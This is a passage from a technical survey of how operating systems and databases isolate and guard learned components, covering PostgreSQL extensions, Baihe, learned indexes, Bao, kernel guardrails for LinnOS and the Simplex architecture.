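- In collaboration mode, it uses them for half of all operations.
- In recommendation mode, it relies on them because they have worked better than the conventional method.
- In emergency mode, it ignores them because they are inadequate or the system is under heavy load.

LAKE's callers wait for each answer, whereas a subsystem in Dubeyko's design receives occasional advice and can keep working in the meantime. A model crash should therefore do less harm, since the conventional method is still in the kernel. But the proposal does not explain how the proxy would detect that the model had stopped. The library is a proof of concept, and Dubeyko gives no measurements of its speed or of what happens after a crash.

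The proposal would also let a model send new program logic into the kernel, possibly as eBPF. A wrong setting usually slows a subsystem down, and the proxy can change it back. But new code can do anything its eBPF program type allows, so it needs the same checks as any other extension.

### A learned model inside the isolation mechanism

*When eBPF Meets Machine Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents O2C, which uses a model to help isolate part of the kernel, whereas in LAKE and Dubeyko's library the model itself needs isolating. O2C is designed for the period after a flaw in part of the kernel is disclosed and before a fix is available. It confines that part while the computer keeps running. Earlier methods required preparing the kernel or hardware before startup.

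O2C attaches eBPF programs to instructions in the flawed component. These programs check where the component writes and jumps, and give it a private stack and heap. From then on, O2C records the type of every object the component allocates.

Objects that already existed have no such record. In a 20-minute test, Wang and colleagues counted more than 3,340 kernel objects that lasted longer than a minute, long enough for an attacker to use one. O2C therefore uses a decision tree to predict an object's type from its contents. If the prediction differs from the type the component's code should be using, O2C records a warning for later investigation. It switches the tree off once it has a record of every object in the component.

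The tree works without floating-point arithmetic because all its inputs are whole numbers. A whole number is at most 7.6 exactly when it is at most 7, so rounding each threshold down does not change the tree's decisions. In tests, the tree identified the exact type of 96.9% of objects in Linux's IPv6 networking code, 89.5% in packet filtering and 80.5% in packet scheduling. A second version, which determines only whether an object belongs to the confined component, was right more than 99.9% of the time, but it cannot detect an attacker who substitutes one of the component's own object types for another.

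O2C slowed most system-wide tests by less than 4%. Confining all the IPv6 code reduced the speed of a web server that used IPv6 by about 5% for 100-kilobyte files and by 20% to 35% for files of 1 or 10 megabytes.

The decision tree is part of the trusted computing base in only a limited sense, because it does not decide whether a write may proceed, so a wrong guess cannot give the component new access to memory. But it is the main check on the older objects, and it examines them only when the kernel frees them, because their contents are most distinctive then. An attacker may already have used one by that time, and if the tree misses the misuse, no one is warned. At 80.5% accuracy, the tree could also raise false alarms on about a fifth of harmless objects. The accuracy tests used ordinary objects, and an attacker who controls an object's contents might be able to make it look like the expected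 type.

The conventional code that O2C adds may be a greater risk than the decision tree. Wang and colleagues assume that the eBPF verifier and the rest of the kernel are sound, and they add helper functions to the kernel. One of these can change the processor's registers, including the stack pointer. A bug in that function could crash or compromise the whole kernel, even if the tree always guessed correctly.

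## How do database systems isolate extensions and learned components?

A database server, like an operating system kernel, is a large program that manages shared state and runs extensions written by outsiders. The plug-in that connects a neural row estimator to PostgreSQL is one such extension, and PostgreSQL does very little to confine it.

### How an extension enters PostgreSQL

Kim, Slot and colleagues (2025), in *Anarchy in the Database*, studied the extension systems of six databases. In PostgreSQL, an extension can add something new, such as a data type or a function that users call in their queries. It can also replace part of the server's own behaviour through a hook, which is a global variable that can hold the address of a function. PostgreSQL had 34 hooks in 2024. A planner plug-in uses one as follows:

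1. The server loads the plug-in's library into its own process and calls the library's start-up function.
2. That function saves any address already in the hook and writes the address of the plug-in's function in its place.
3. When a query reaches that point in the planner, the server calls the plug-in's function instead of its own code.
4. The plug-in does its work and then calls the function whose address it saved, so that extensions loaded earlier also run.

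The last step is only a convention. PostgreSQL cannot check that a plug-in follows it, and a plug-in can change the data before passing it on.

Once a hook calls a plug-in written in C, the plug-in can reach all the state in the server, including the tables and indexes, the catalogs, the buffer pool, the plan of the current query and the data of other extensions. PostgreSQL's access controls don't prevent this. The server checks a user's permissions when it plans and executes a query, but a plug-in can call the lower-level functions that read and write tables, which don't check permissions. A row estimator could therefore read a salary table that the current user isn't allowed to see, without exploiting a bug.

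### Conflicts between extensions

Extensions that work alone can fail when installed together. Kim and colleagues collected 441 PostgreSQL extensions and analysed their source code. They then tested every pair of the 96 extensions that had the necessary installation scripts, in both installation orders. For each pair, they installed both extensions on one server, ran the extensions' own tests, and ran pgbench, a standard PostgreSQL benchmark, to check that the rest of the server still worked.

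The paper describes its main result, 16.8%, in two ways. In the abstract, it is the share of extensions that are incompatible with at least one other, while in the results section, it is the share of pairs that failed. The second description fits the experiment better, since the researchers ran only 96 of the 441 extensions.

Some of these failures were false alarms. Many extensions' tests compare the server's output with stored text, and a second extension can change that output harmlessly. Among the 20 extensions that failed most often, 255 of 380 tests failed, and 29.2% of those failures came from such comparisons. If the same share applied to all the failures, about 12% of pairs would have real conflicts. But the tests could also miss conflicts that appear only under heavy load or in unusual queries.

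The real conflicts included crashes and deadlocks. One extension, lsm3, made the server hang when combined with any of 16 others. The server failed to start if it loaded any other extension before Citus, which spreads a database over several machines.

Other conflicts raised no error. The extension pg_hint_plan lets a user dictate the order in which the server joins tables, but this did not work when TimescaleDB was also present. Two extensions that collect statistics about queries also interfered with each other, and one recorded incorrect data. A learned estimator trained on those statistics would learn from the incorrect data.

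Extensions that only added functions failed in 10.7% of their pairings on average, compared with 22.2% for those that also used other features. Extensions with more than four hooks were also more likely to fail. Kim and colleagues tested 55 such factors with a loose statistical threshold, at which five or six would appear significant by chance, so the weaker correlations are weak evidence. The general pattern is still plausible, because two extensions that change the same part of the planner can easily break assumptions that the other relies on.

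### Protection in six databases

Kim and colleagues found no incompatible extensions in the other five databases, which allow extensions to do less. They rated the isolation and security of each system:

| Database | Rating | Main restriction | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | None | An administrator normally chooses what to load | C extensions can reach everything and share hooks |
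| MySQL and MariaDB | Low | The server calls each extension itself, so one cannot intercept another | Auditing extensions receive the same data and can change it |
| DuckDB | Low | DuckDB signs the extensions in its repositories | Optimizer extensions share one query plan |
| SQLite | Medium | Only one file-system extension can run at a time, and the user can disable loading | Extensions in C can misuse memory |
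| Redis | High | Extensions only add commands that work through the key-value store | Extensions in C can misuse memory |

These ratings mostly describe each database's extension interface. A Redis extension has no official access to the server's internal data, but its C code runs in the server's process, where a stray pointer can still reach that data. One extension, pam_auth, replaces Redis's user authentication, although Redis has no interface for this. DuckDB's signatures confirm where an extension came from, but not that its code is free of bugs. None of the six databases sandboxes its native extensions or analyses them for safety before loading.

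### Restricted languages

PostgreSQL restricts some functions that users write in higher-level languages. It calls a language *trusted* if the language limits what a function can do, so ordinary users are allowed to write functions in it. The word has almost the opposite meaning in "trusted core", which is software that the system relies on without such limits.

PostgreSQL offers both a trusted and an untrusted version of Perl. It refuses to create a function in the trusted version if the function contains a forbidden operation. The untrusted version offers the full language, so its functions can, for example, send mail. Crunchy Data's *Trusted and Untrusted PL/Perl* explains that these functions can do anything the database administrator could do. Only superusers, the most privileged database accounts, can create them.

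According to PostgreSQL's *PL/Python*, Python is available only as an untrusted language because it offers no way to restrict what a function does. Most machine-learning software has a Python interface, so PL/Python is the easiest way to call a model from a query. When a model is called this way, the only protection is the superuser's judgement about what to install.

Letting ordinary users install extensions creates another risk, as Kim and colleagues show with pg_cron, an extension that runs scheduled jobs. Google's cloud service lets these users install some extensions, and they then own the extensions' tables. A user could attach a trigger, a function that runs whenever a table changes, to pg_cron's table. When pg_cron's background process next wrote to the table, it would run the user's function with full administrator rights. Google modified pg_cron to prevent this confused deputy problem.

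### Separate processes and containers

Some commercial databases, such as Oracle, run extensions in a separate process. *Secure and Efficient Implementation of Abstract Data Types for Databases* (1991) proposed giving extensions their own protection domains and a limited area of shared memory. A call and return would take 100 to 200 processor instructions. The design would stop stray writes, endless loops and arbitrary system calls, but not deliberately hostile code such as Trojan horses.

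The overhead of a separate process depends heavily on how much data has to move between processes. *AnyBlox* (Gienieczko, Kuschewski and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which sending data to a function in a local container added 10% to a machine-learning classification task. In the paper's own test, the function only decompressed data, at 6.5 gigabytes per second. The data transferred at 1.5 gigabytes per second, so the transfer took 80% of the total time. A row estimator is closer to the classification task, because it does a lot of arithmetic on a small message.

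### WebAssembly functions

A WebAssembly sandbox avoids most of this transfer because it runs inside the server's process. ScyllaDB, a distributed database, introduced WebAssembly functions as an experimental feature. A user includes the program in the command that creates the function, and the database runs the function on the values in each row. ScyllaDB chose the Wasmtime runtime and planned to rewrite the surrounding code so that functions could run within strict latency limits.

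AnyBlox uses WebAssembly to read unfamiliar file formats. Normally, every database needs its own decoder for every format, so new formats spread slowly. AnyBlox puts a decoder in the file along with the data, which means that the database has to run a stranger's program:

1. AnyBlox compiles the decoder to native code, which takes about 2 milliseconds, and keeps the result for later use.
2. It maps the data file into the sandbox's memory as read-only, so it doesn't have to copy the file.
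3. The database requests a range of rows, for example 10,000 at a time.
4. The decoder writes those rows into its own memory. AnyBlox translates their addresses so that the database can read them there.

The decoder can request more memory, but it cannot make system calls, so it has no access to other files, the network or a clock.

Gienieczko and colleagues compared a sandboxed decoder with the same decoder in native code on TPC-H, a standard set of analytical queries. The sandbox made reading the main table 5% slower but whole queries only 1% slower, which was within measurement noise. Whole queries slowed less because the query engine spent about 80% of its time on other work, such as joining tables. Wahbe and colleagues similarly found that sandboxing polygon functions in POSTGRES added at most 5.7% to query time.

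In tests of decoding alone, the gap was much wider. Native code was about 40% faster at expanding runs of repeated numbers. On compressed text, the sandboxed decoder trailed native code by more than 43%, partly because it had to split each 8-byte read into two. Each call into the sandbox took less than 100 nanoseconds, so the slowdown came almost entirely from the code inside it.

The sandbox protects the server's memory but not the query's result. If a decoder turns a balance of 100 into 900, the user gets the wrong balance.

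### Write-protecting the buffer pool

A database can also guard its shared memory against its own code. Sullivan and Stonebraker, in *Using Write Protected Data Structures To Improve Software Fault Tolerance* (1991), modified POSTGRES and its operating system to keep the buffer pool read-only in hardware. A stray write would then cause a fault immediately. They compared three ways for the server to make legitimate changes:

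- With *expose page*, one system call makes a page writable and another protects it again after the change. In the meantime, any server process can write anywhere on that page.
- With *deferred write*, the server changes a private copy of the record. At the end of the transaction, a system call copies the record back into the protected page, which the server process itself can never write to.
- With *expose segment*, one system call makes all the protected data writable and another protects it again. This is convenient for code that changes several pages, but that code can then damage any of them.

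Deferred write would stop the stray write to the accounts page. Expose page would also stop it, unless a process was changing a record on the same page at that moment.

Sullivan and Stonebraker measured how much memory protection slowed a run of 2,000 simple banking transactions. Protecting the buffer pool added 2% to 11% to the running time, depending on the method and whether the disk or the processor limited the speed. Protecting all shared memory, including the lock table, added 5% to 87%. For read-only transactions, protecting the buffer pool had no measurable effect, but protecting all shared memory added 70% to 116%, probably because even a read has to update the lock table.

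The paper estimates the method's benefit from six studies of operating system errors, in which 20% to 30% of the errors involved wrong memory addresses. The estimate is rough because some of those errors would miss the protected pages and others would crash the program anyway, and the paper did not test how many failures the method prevents. The method also doesn't stop hostile code, which can make the system call that removes the protection.

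Write protection might also shorten recovery. If a process fails and the hardware has kept it from damaging shared memory, the server can restart only that process and leave everyone else connected. Sullivan and Stonebraker acknowledge a small risk that this leaves unnoticed damage in place, which a full restart would discard.

Memory protection keys could now do much of this without a system call for every change. *Using Codewords to Protect Database Data from a Class of Software Errors* (1999) proposes an alternative that needs no special hardware. The server keeps a short code for each region of data in memory, so it can detect a stray change before another transaction uses the data. PostgreSQL's page checksums can't do this, because the server computes them only when it writes a page to disk.

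### Baihe

Baihe, the design that Pfadler and colleagues developed at Alibaba, applies process isolation to learned models in PostgreSQL. It gives each model its own *background worker*, a separate process that the database server starts and manages. A request for a row estimate works as follows:

1. A database user with the right permissions registers a trained model for certain tables and starts its worker. The worker loads the model and waits for requests.
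2. When a query arrives, a hook passes it to Baihe's *shadow planner*, a modified copy of PostgreSQL's planner inside the extension.
3. When the shadow planner needs an estimate, it packs the names of the tables and the query's conditions into a message. It puts the message on a queue in shared memory.
4. The worker runs the model and returns the fraction of rows that it expects to match, or a flag that indicates an error.
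5. The shadow planner uses that fraction. If the worker returns an error or is unavailable, the planner falls back on PostgreSQL's own estimate.

Pfadler and colleagues copied the planner because PostgreSQL had no hooks at the time for replacing the size estimate for a single table or a join. They could add these hooks to their copy without changing the server's source code. But a copied planner is hard to maintain because its developers have to follow every change to the original. Kim and colleagues found code copied from PostgreSQL in 73 of the 441 extensions they studied. Citus alone had 44 reported issues involving copied functions.

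The design also reduces the amount of software that runs beside the database. Specialists train the model elsewhere, and Baihe's compiler turns it into a small library that needs no machine-learning framework. Baihe also has a development mode, in which the worker runs the model in Python.

**Only the model runs in the worker.** The hooks, the shadow planner and the code that packs the messages run inside the database process with full access to its memory, so a bug in any of them can do as much damage as a bug in any other C extension. This design is still better than putting the model and its runtime in the database process too.

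The fallback also needs a time limit, because a worker stuck in a loop returns no error and may still appear available. Baihe sends its requests asynchronously, so the planner could stop waiting after a few milliseconds, but Pfadler and colleagues specify no limit.

The Baihe paper also describes using the framework for Neo, a model that produces an entire query plan. The worker's plan goes straight to the server's query executor. Checking a plan is harder than checking that a fraction lies between 0 and 1, because a plan has many parts that have to fit together. A faulty plan could crash the server or return the wrong rows.

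The Baihe paper makes a reasonable case for its design, but it reports no experiment that measures performance or tests how well the fallback works when a worker fails.

### When a background worker crashes

PostgreSQL's rules for background workers weaken Baihe's fallback. PostgreSQL's *Background Worker Processes* says that every worker must attach to the server's shared memory, which contains the buffer pool. It warns that workers written in C have "unrestricted access to data" and advises administrators to allow only carefully audited ones. A stray write in the model's runtime could therefore reach the accounts page, even though the runtime is in a separate process.

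A worker's failure affects the rest of the server differently depending on how the worker ends. A process normally returns a number, called its exit status, when it ends. If a worker returns 0 or 1, the rest of the server keeps running. Any other ending, such as a crash from an invalid memory access, restarts the whole server, just as a crash in any other PostgreSQL process would. Robert Haas explained this rule in *bgworker crashed or not?*, a developers' discussion started by Houska (2014).

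The PostgreSQL change *Never crash-and-restart for bgworkers without shared memory access* exempted background workers that did not use shared memory from crash-and-restart. Older versions allowed such workers, but all workers now need shared memory access, so the exemption is no longer useful.

Baihe's planner can therefore fall back if the worker catches and reports an error or exits cleanly. If the worker crashes, PostgreSQL also ends the session waiting for the estimate, so the planner cannot fall back.

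After reinitialising, PostgreSQL immediately restarts a crashed worker unless the extension has registered it to never restart. So a damaged model file that crashes the worker during loading could bring the whole server down repeatedly.

An operator can avoid this by running the model in a process that PostgreSQL does not manage. The process would have its own operating-system account and no access to the server's shared memory, and would communicate with the plug-in through a socket. If the process crashed, the connection would close and the planner could use PostgreSQL's statistics instead. Pfadler and colleagues rejected a completely separate service because they thought it would make the system less robust and harder to maintain. They also wanted to use shared memory to avoid converting data into messages. For a row estimator, however, the messages are small, and protecting other users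 from a crash is probably worth the extra administration.

### After Baihe

Pfadler and colleagues planned to release Baihe as open-source software in early 2022 and a version for production use later that year. It is unclear whether they did. Three of them later worked on a different system, PilotScope (Zhu, Weng and colleagues, 2024).

PilotScope is a general tool for connecting learned methods to databases. Each method runs as a *driver*, and a separate component of PilotScope passes information between the drivers and the database. A driver can collect data from the database or send it instructions. For example, PilotScope can replace the database's row estimates with a model's.

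PilotScope is designed mainly to let machine-learning researchers and database developers work without learning the details of each other's software, rather than to contain failures. It comes with modified source code for PostgreSQL and for Spark, a system for processing large datasets, so an operator has to trust these changes as part of the core. Baihe, by contrast, did not modify the server's source code.

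Queries can also apply a model to the data itself, for example to classify the text in each row. *IMLane* (2026) presents a framework for running such AI functions efficiently inside a database engine. These functions process far more data than a row estimator, so copying data between processes would slow them down more. Their mistakes also appear directly in the query's results.

### What does isolation add to a query?

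Batching requests to a model in a separate process reduces the time spent on isolation. Suppose the planner needs 200 row estimates for a query, each estimate takes the model 50 microseconds, and each round trip to the model's process takes 10 microseconds. Requesting the estimates one at a time takes 200 × (50 + 10) = 12,000 microseconds, or 12 milliseconds. Sending all 200 requests in one message requires only one round trip, which reduces the total to about 10 milliseconds.

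The table compares this with running the model inside the server and with running it in a WebAssembly sandbox. The WebAssembly figures use the 1.9-times slowdown that Vandenberghe and colleagues measured for an image classifier. The totals assume that the estimates do not change the query's plan.

| Where the model runs | Time for 200 estimates | Total for a one-second query | Total for a one-millisecond lookup |
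|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the server, no isolation | 10 ms | 1.010 s | 11 ms |
| Separate process, one request at a time | 12 ms | 1.012 s | 13 ms |
| Separate process, one batch | About 10 ms | 1.010 s | 11 ms |
| WebAssembly sandbox | 19 ms | 1.019 s | 20 ms |

Even the slowest option adds less than 2% to the one-second query, which a better plan could easily make up for. But every option, including the one without isolation, adds far too much time to the one-millisecond lookup. The model's calculations account for most of the added time, so moving it into the server would save little. A real lookup in a single table would need fewer estimates, but even ten would add 0.6 milliseconds if the model ran in a separate process.

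The plug-in should therefore skip the model for fast queries. It could first let PostgreSQL make a conventional plan and run the model only if PostgreSQL estimates that the query will be slow. But that estimate can be badly wrong, as it was for the addresses in Washington. The plug-in would then skip the model for some slow queries because PostgreSQL underestimated their running time, and those queries most need a better estimate.

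## What if a confined model gives a valid but wrong answer?

Memory isolation cannot stop a row estimator from returning 27 when 3,500 rows match, because the estimator is allowed to send that message. The planner would receive the same 27 even if the estimator ran in a virtual machine or on another computer.

A range check would also accept 27. Only counting the rows would confirm the estimate, and the estimate exists to avoid that work. The main remedy is to design the interface so that every answer the core accepts leads to a correct result, and only the speed depends on the model. PostgreSQL's planner already uses row estimates this way. An index needs more care because queries use it to find data, and a query that misses an existing row returns the wrong result.

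### Learned indexes

Databases usually find a key, such as an account number, with a B-tree, a tree of sorted pages that narrows down the key's location step by step. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (Kraska, Beutel and colleagues, 2017) proposed using a model to predict the location instead. The model learns roughly where each key is in a sorted array.

The predictions are rarely exact. After training, a program therefore runs the model on every stored key and records the largest error. Suppose that error is 128 positions in either direction. A lookup then works as follows:

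1. The model predicts that the key is at position 412,000.
2. Trusted code limits the search to positions 411,872 to 412,128, which is 257 entries.
3. It compares the key with the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the key, and repeats. This takes at most 9 comparisons.
4. It returns the key's position or reports that the key is absent.

Without a model, searching an array of 200 million keys this way would take up to 28 comparisons. On about 200 million map records, Kraska and colleagues measured 82 nanoseconds per lookup for their best learned index and 265 for their fastest B-tree. The learned index used 1.5 megabytes of memory, and the B-tree used 13.1.

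The model only determines where the search begins, and conventional code compares the actual keys. The search doesn't need a recorded error. It can start at the prediction and double its distance from there until it has passed the key, then repeatedly halve the last interval to find it. If the model predicts position 412,000 and the key is at 900,000, this takes about 40 comparisons. The lookup still finds the key, but more slowly than it would with no model.

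Kraska and colleagues also limit how slow the index can get. They divide the keys among many small models and use a B-tree in place of any model whose largest error exceeds a threshold. If the data were so irregular that every model had to be replaced, the index would be almost entirely a B-tree.

The recorded error covers only keys that are in the array. A query for all orders since noon needs the first entry at or after noon, even if nobody ordered at exactly noon. The model's prediction for noon may be too far from that entry, particularly if its predictions don't always increase with the key. Trusted code can guard against this by widening the search whenever the result is at the edge of the range it searched.

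### How a learned index can lose keys

Inserting data can make the recorded error out of date. Suppose the recorded error is 128, and the model predicts position 412,000 for a key at position 412,120. If users then insert ten smaller keys, this key moves to position 412,130. The search still stops at 412,128, so the index reports that the key doesn't exist. Li, Hua and colleagues (2019) describe this failure in *A Scalable Learned Index Scheme in Storage Systems*. If the key were an account number, the customer's account would seem to have vanished. A server that relied on the index to keep account numbers unique could also accept a second account with the same number. Isolation cannot detect the problem, because no code has accessed memory that it shouldn't.

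There are several ways to prevent a wrong answer. Kraska and colleagues suggest keeping new keys in a separate buffer, which every lookup also searches, and merging them into the array from time to time, retraining the model if necessary. Li and colleagues attach short sorted lists of new keys to the existing entries, so the keys the model has learned never move. The *LMG Index* (2025) searches within the recorded error first and widens the search if it doesn't find the key.

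*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey, concludes that a learned index for time-critical use needs a certified or continuously monitored error bound and a way to correct errors or fall back. It describes a similar safeguard for Bloom filters, which are compact structures that test whether a key might be in a set. A Bloom filter must never reject a key that is in the set, so a learned version adds a conventional filter for the keys that its classifier might wrongly reject.

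All these safeguards are code in the trusted core, and that code can have bugs too. In *Synchronized Rebuilds*, Namuganga and Bindschaedler (2026) tested 13 indexes in more than 4,000 runs and read back every inserted key. Three of the five learned indexes that allow several threads to insert at once either lost keys or stopped making progress.

The worst losses were in ALEX-OL, which leaves gaps in its arrays for new keys. In eight stress runs with 32 threads, the released version crashed once and lost between 19% and 92% of a sample of keys in three others. When the index grew at the top, it failed to update its record of how deep each part was. That outdated record, not out-of-date error bounds, caused a later rebuild to overwrite pointers to neighbouring parts. In another defect, the index stored a key on one side of a rounding boundary and lookups searched the other. After the researchers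 fixed these defects, ALEX-OL found every key in all 120 test runs.

The cause of the other two failures is less certain. FINEdex lost one or two keys in two of nine runs, and XIndex made no progress for 40 minutes in four of nine. The researchers had replaced a proprietary mathematical routine in both and could not rule out that this contributed to the failures.

The standard benchmark for these indexes would not have detected the lost keys. It counts how often an index reports a successful insertion, but never checks that the keys are there. Anyone adopting a learned index should therefore first run a stress test that reads back every key.

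An index that always gives correct answers can still stall. When an operator first loads data into ALEX-OL, it fills every block of keys to 70%, and it later rebuilds any block that reaches 80%. The blocks therefore tend to need rebuilding at about the same time, and other operations that reach a block during its rebuild have to keep retrying until the rebuild ends. An index that starts with 100 million keys has its first burst of rebuilds at about 114 million. The slowest insertion took 7.7 milliseconds during these bursts, compared with 0.68 milliseconds at other times. Namuganga and Bindschaedler added a temporary buffer to hold insertions during a rebuild and four background threads to do the rebuilding. This reduced the number of insertions slower than 100 microseconds from 71,367 to 4,315, out of 300 million.

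### Choosing among correct query plans

Marcus, Negi and colleagues (2020), in *Bao*, apply the same principle to whole query plans. Neo produces a plan itself, but Bao leaves that work to the conventional planner:

1. Bao sends the query to the planner several times, each time with a different set of hints, such as an instruction not to use loop joins. A loop join goes through one table and looks for matches in another table for each row.
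2. The planner produces one plan for each set of hints.
3. A neural network predicts how long each plan will take.
4. Bao chooses a plan, the server runs it, and Bao records the actual time for later training.

Marcus and colleagues assume that every set of hints Bao is permitted to choose leads to a plan that returns the correct result. An operator has to exclude any set that leaves the planner no valid choice, such as one that disables all three of PostgreSQL's join methods. If a query runs badly, an engineer can see which hints Bao chose and forbid them.

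A correct query plan can still be very slow. Disabling loop joins made one benchmark query three times faster and another almost 50 times slower. The network that best fits past queries may be wrong about plans that were rare among them, so Bao deliberately experiments by picking at random among networks that fit reasonably well. This method, called Thompson sampling, leads to varied choices while there is little data and steadier ones later. These experiments make some users' queries run slower. On a benchmark of 113 queries, Bao slowed down three, each by less than 3 seconds.

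Independent comparisons have been less favourable to learned optimisers. *Is Your Learned Query Optimizer Behaving As You Expect?* (2023) found that consistently beating PostgreSQL was harder than expected. In one test in *GenJoin* (2024), AutoSteer, which also chooses hints, took 163 seconds to run a set of queries, 9 seconds longer than PostgreSQL. HybridQO, another learned optimiser, took 209 seconds. GenJoin's own method was faster than PostgreSQL.

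Newer systems try to cause fewer slowdowns. *RELOAD* (2026) retains and transfers what a learned optimiser has learned. In its best configuration on PostgreSQL, it had up to 2.4 times fewer slowdowns than Bao and up to 2.3 times fewer than LOGER, another learned optimiser. *LQRS* (2025), which works in Spark SQL, postpones some decisions until the query is running, when it can use actual row counts instead of predictions. It caused fewer slowdowns than Lero, a learned optimiser that compares many plans in advance. AutoSteer did worse on complex queries in the same tests because it tended to switch off computationally intensive planning rules that those queries needed.

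In these results, slowdowns fall across a set of queries, but nothing limits how slow any single query can get. Companies remain hesitant to use learned optimisers in production, according to *Query Optimization in the Wild* (2025). The paper describes one production system that changes plans in small steps and uses a second model to screen out changes likely to slow queries down. *HERO* (2024) reports that Microsoft's QO-Advisor changes only one hint at a time and tests the new plan against the old one, which reduces the risk but also rules out some of the best plans.

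A time budget gives a firmer limit. Suppose the conventional plan takes 1 second and the model's choice would take 50. If the server stops the model's plan after 2 seconds and starts the conventional one, the query takes about 3 seconds. The worst case is the budget plus the conventional plan's running time and any cleanup time. The server can switch plans only if it hasn't sent any rows to the user, and it must first undo any changes the query made.

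The budget should cover planning too, because even conventional planners sometimes stall. *EXPLAIN Yourself! Finding Query Planner Stalls Across DBMSes* (2026) found queries that took more than three minutes just to plan on each of seven database systems. It recommends a fast fallback for planning that exceeds a time budget. Such a budget is even more important for Bao, which makes a plan for every set of hints.

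### Guardrails in the operating system

Operating system policies raise a similar problem. LinnOS, the model that predicts slow disk requests, chooses between drives that hold the same data, so a wrong prediction can slow a request but cannot return the wrong file. If the model is wrong often enough, though, the system would run faster without it, and something has to detect that.

Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, propose a general framework of guardrails for this purpose. A kernel developer states a property that should hold and an action to take if it doesn't. The framework is designed to turn these statements into monitoring code that runs in the kernel, either as eBPF programs or as kernel modules. There are six kinds of property:

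| Property | What the guardrail looks at | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | Inputs | The range and quartiles of the inputs match the training data |
| Robust decisions | Outputs | A little noise in network measurements doesn't change the sending rate sharply |
| Legal outputs | Outputs | A memory allocation fits in the available memory |
| Decision quality | System behaviour | A cache policy gets more hits than discarding items at random |
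| Decision overhead | System behaviour | The model saves more time than it takes to run |
| Fairness and liveness | System behaviour | No task that is ready to run waits more than 100 milliseconds |

Checking that an output is legal can stop a bad decision before it takes effect. Checks on system behaviour detect problems only after some harm is done, but they don't require knowledge of how the model works. They would also be useful for conventional policies. The overhead check would have caught the problem in the LAKE experiments, where LinnOS's neural network slowed reads on newer drives.

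If a property doesn't hold, the guardrail can take four kinds of action:

- It can *report* the problem by recording the inputs and the state of the system for later study.
- It can *replace* the model with a conventional policy.
- It can have the model *retrained* on newer data. This happens in the background, and the system has to prevent hostile programs from triggering it over and over.
- It can *deprioritise* or end some tasks to free up resources.

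Saxena and colleagues separate the *rule*, which states what should be true, from the *trigger*, which determines when to check it. A trigger can be a timer or a call to a particular function. A developer could check that a memory allocation is legal every time the model makes one, but check average latency only every ten seconds. If the checks take too much processor time, the developer can change the timer without changing the rule.

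Many rules need data from several parts of the kernel. The average time to handle a page fault, for example, depends on every piece of code that can cause one. The framework therefore has a shared store where kernel code saves measurements and guardrails read them.

### Switching off LinnOS

The guardrail for LinnOS watches for *false submits*, requests that the model expected to be fast but that went to a slow disk. It works as follows:

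1. LinnOS keeps the current share of false submits in the shared store.
2. A timer triggers the check once a second.
3. The rule requires the share to be at most 5%.
4. If it is higher, the guardrail changes a setting in the store from "on" to "off".
5. LinnOS reads that setting before using its predictions. When it is off, requests follow Linux's default policy.

The change to LinnOS itself is small. In slides for a talk on the paper, Saxena and colleagues show only a check of the setting and a line that saves the false-submit rate.

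The only experimental evidence is one graph of average latency over time. Latency falls after the guardrail switches the model off, but it stays higher in a run without the guardrail. The graph shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it would switch off a useful model or how well the 5% limit suits other disks and workloads.

Wrong predictions can also do harm during the one second between checks. If a request arrives every 4 microseconds, LinnOS handles 250,000 requests in that time. A shorter interval would catch problems sooner but take more processor time and make the checks more sensitive to chance. The rule also does not cover the opposite mistake, when the model predicts that a fast disk will be slow and needlessly sends the request elsewhere.

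The published guardrail has no rule for switching the model back on. Once the model is off, the system has no new false submits to count, so it can't measure whether the model has become reliable again. It could keep running the model without using its predictions and compare them with the actual latencies, but it would still have the overhead of running the model.

Saxena and colleagues warn that guardrails can interfere with one another. Suppose one guardrail switches a model off when it uses too much processor time, and another switches it on when disk requests become slow. If the model speeds up requests but uses a lot of processor time, the two guardrails could keep switching it on and off. How to prevent this is an open question.

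SOL, a 2022 framework for learned programs on cloud servers, also combines monitoring with corrective action. Developers write functions that check a model's inputs, outputs and performance, and others that respond to problems. Saxena and colleagues, who propose an alternative framework, object that each check covers only one learned program. If a learned scheduler and a learned memory manager together make a database slow, both programs may still pass their own checks. They also argue that SOL leaves too much work to developers, who must write each performance check. Their guardrails would allow a single rule about the database's latency, whatever the cause of a slowdown, but someone would still have to choose the limit and decide which model to switch off.

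A system can also limit a model's influence from the start. In Orca, a learned controller for network traffic, a conventional algorithm called Cubic makes the rapid adjustments, and the model intervenes only at longer intervals. This keeps many of Cubic's predictable properties, but Saxena and colleagues note that the design is specific to network traffic.

### The Simplex architecture

The problem is harder in physical control systems, because switching to the fallback too late may not help. If a neural network lets a balancing pole tip too far, no other controller can save it. The 1994 *Simplex architecture* combines a complex controller, a simple one that engineers can analyse, and a monitor that lets the complex controller act only while the simple one could still recover the system.

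At the Sant'Anna school in Pisa, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues combined this design with isolation (*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, 2026). They used a hypervisor to split a small computer into two virtual machines. One runs Linux and a neural network. The other runs the simple controller and the monitor, and only it can read the critical sensors and drive the motors. If the hypervisor works correctly, a fault or an attack in the Linux machine cannot disable the monitor.

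They first tested it on a pole that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm. The state of the system, **x**, consists of four numbers, the angles of the arm and the pole and the speed at which each is changing. The monitor calculates an instability index:

index = **x**ᵀ*P***x**

*P* is a table of fixed numbers that the researchers worked out in advance so that the simple controller should be able to recover from any state with an index below 1. An index of 0 means the pole is perfectly balanced. The monitor switches to the simple controller when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network only after the index falls below 0.1. If the index is 0.6, the active controller stays in control. The gap between the two limits prevents rapid switching, and a similar gap could help with guardrails in an operating system.

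In one test, somebody pushed the pole and the network drove it towards falling. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which brought the pole back, and the network then resumed control. The monitor detects this kind of failure from the state of the pole alone, so it doesn't need to identify the cause. It also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest exchange with the network took 3.976 milliseconds, just inside the 4-millisecond control cycle.

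The guarantee is weaker than the formula suggests. Nesti and colleagues estimated the recoverable region with a mathematical model of the pole. They tested points along the region's boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the simple controller handled all of them, but they acknowledge that this isn't proof. A single bad command could also move the pole from a safe state past the point of recovery before the next check. Preventing this requires predicting each command's effect before carrying it out. The team left out that step because the timing was tight, and the problem never occurred in their tests.

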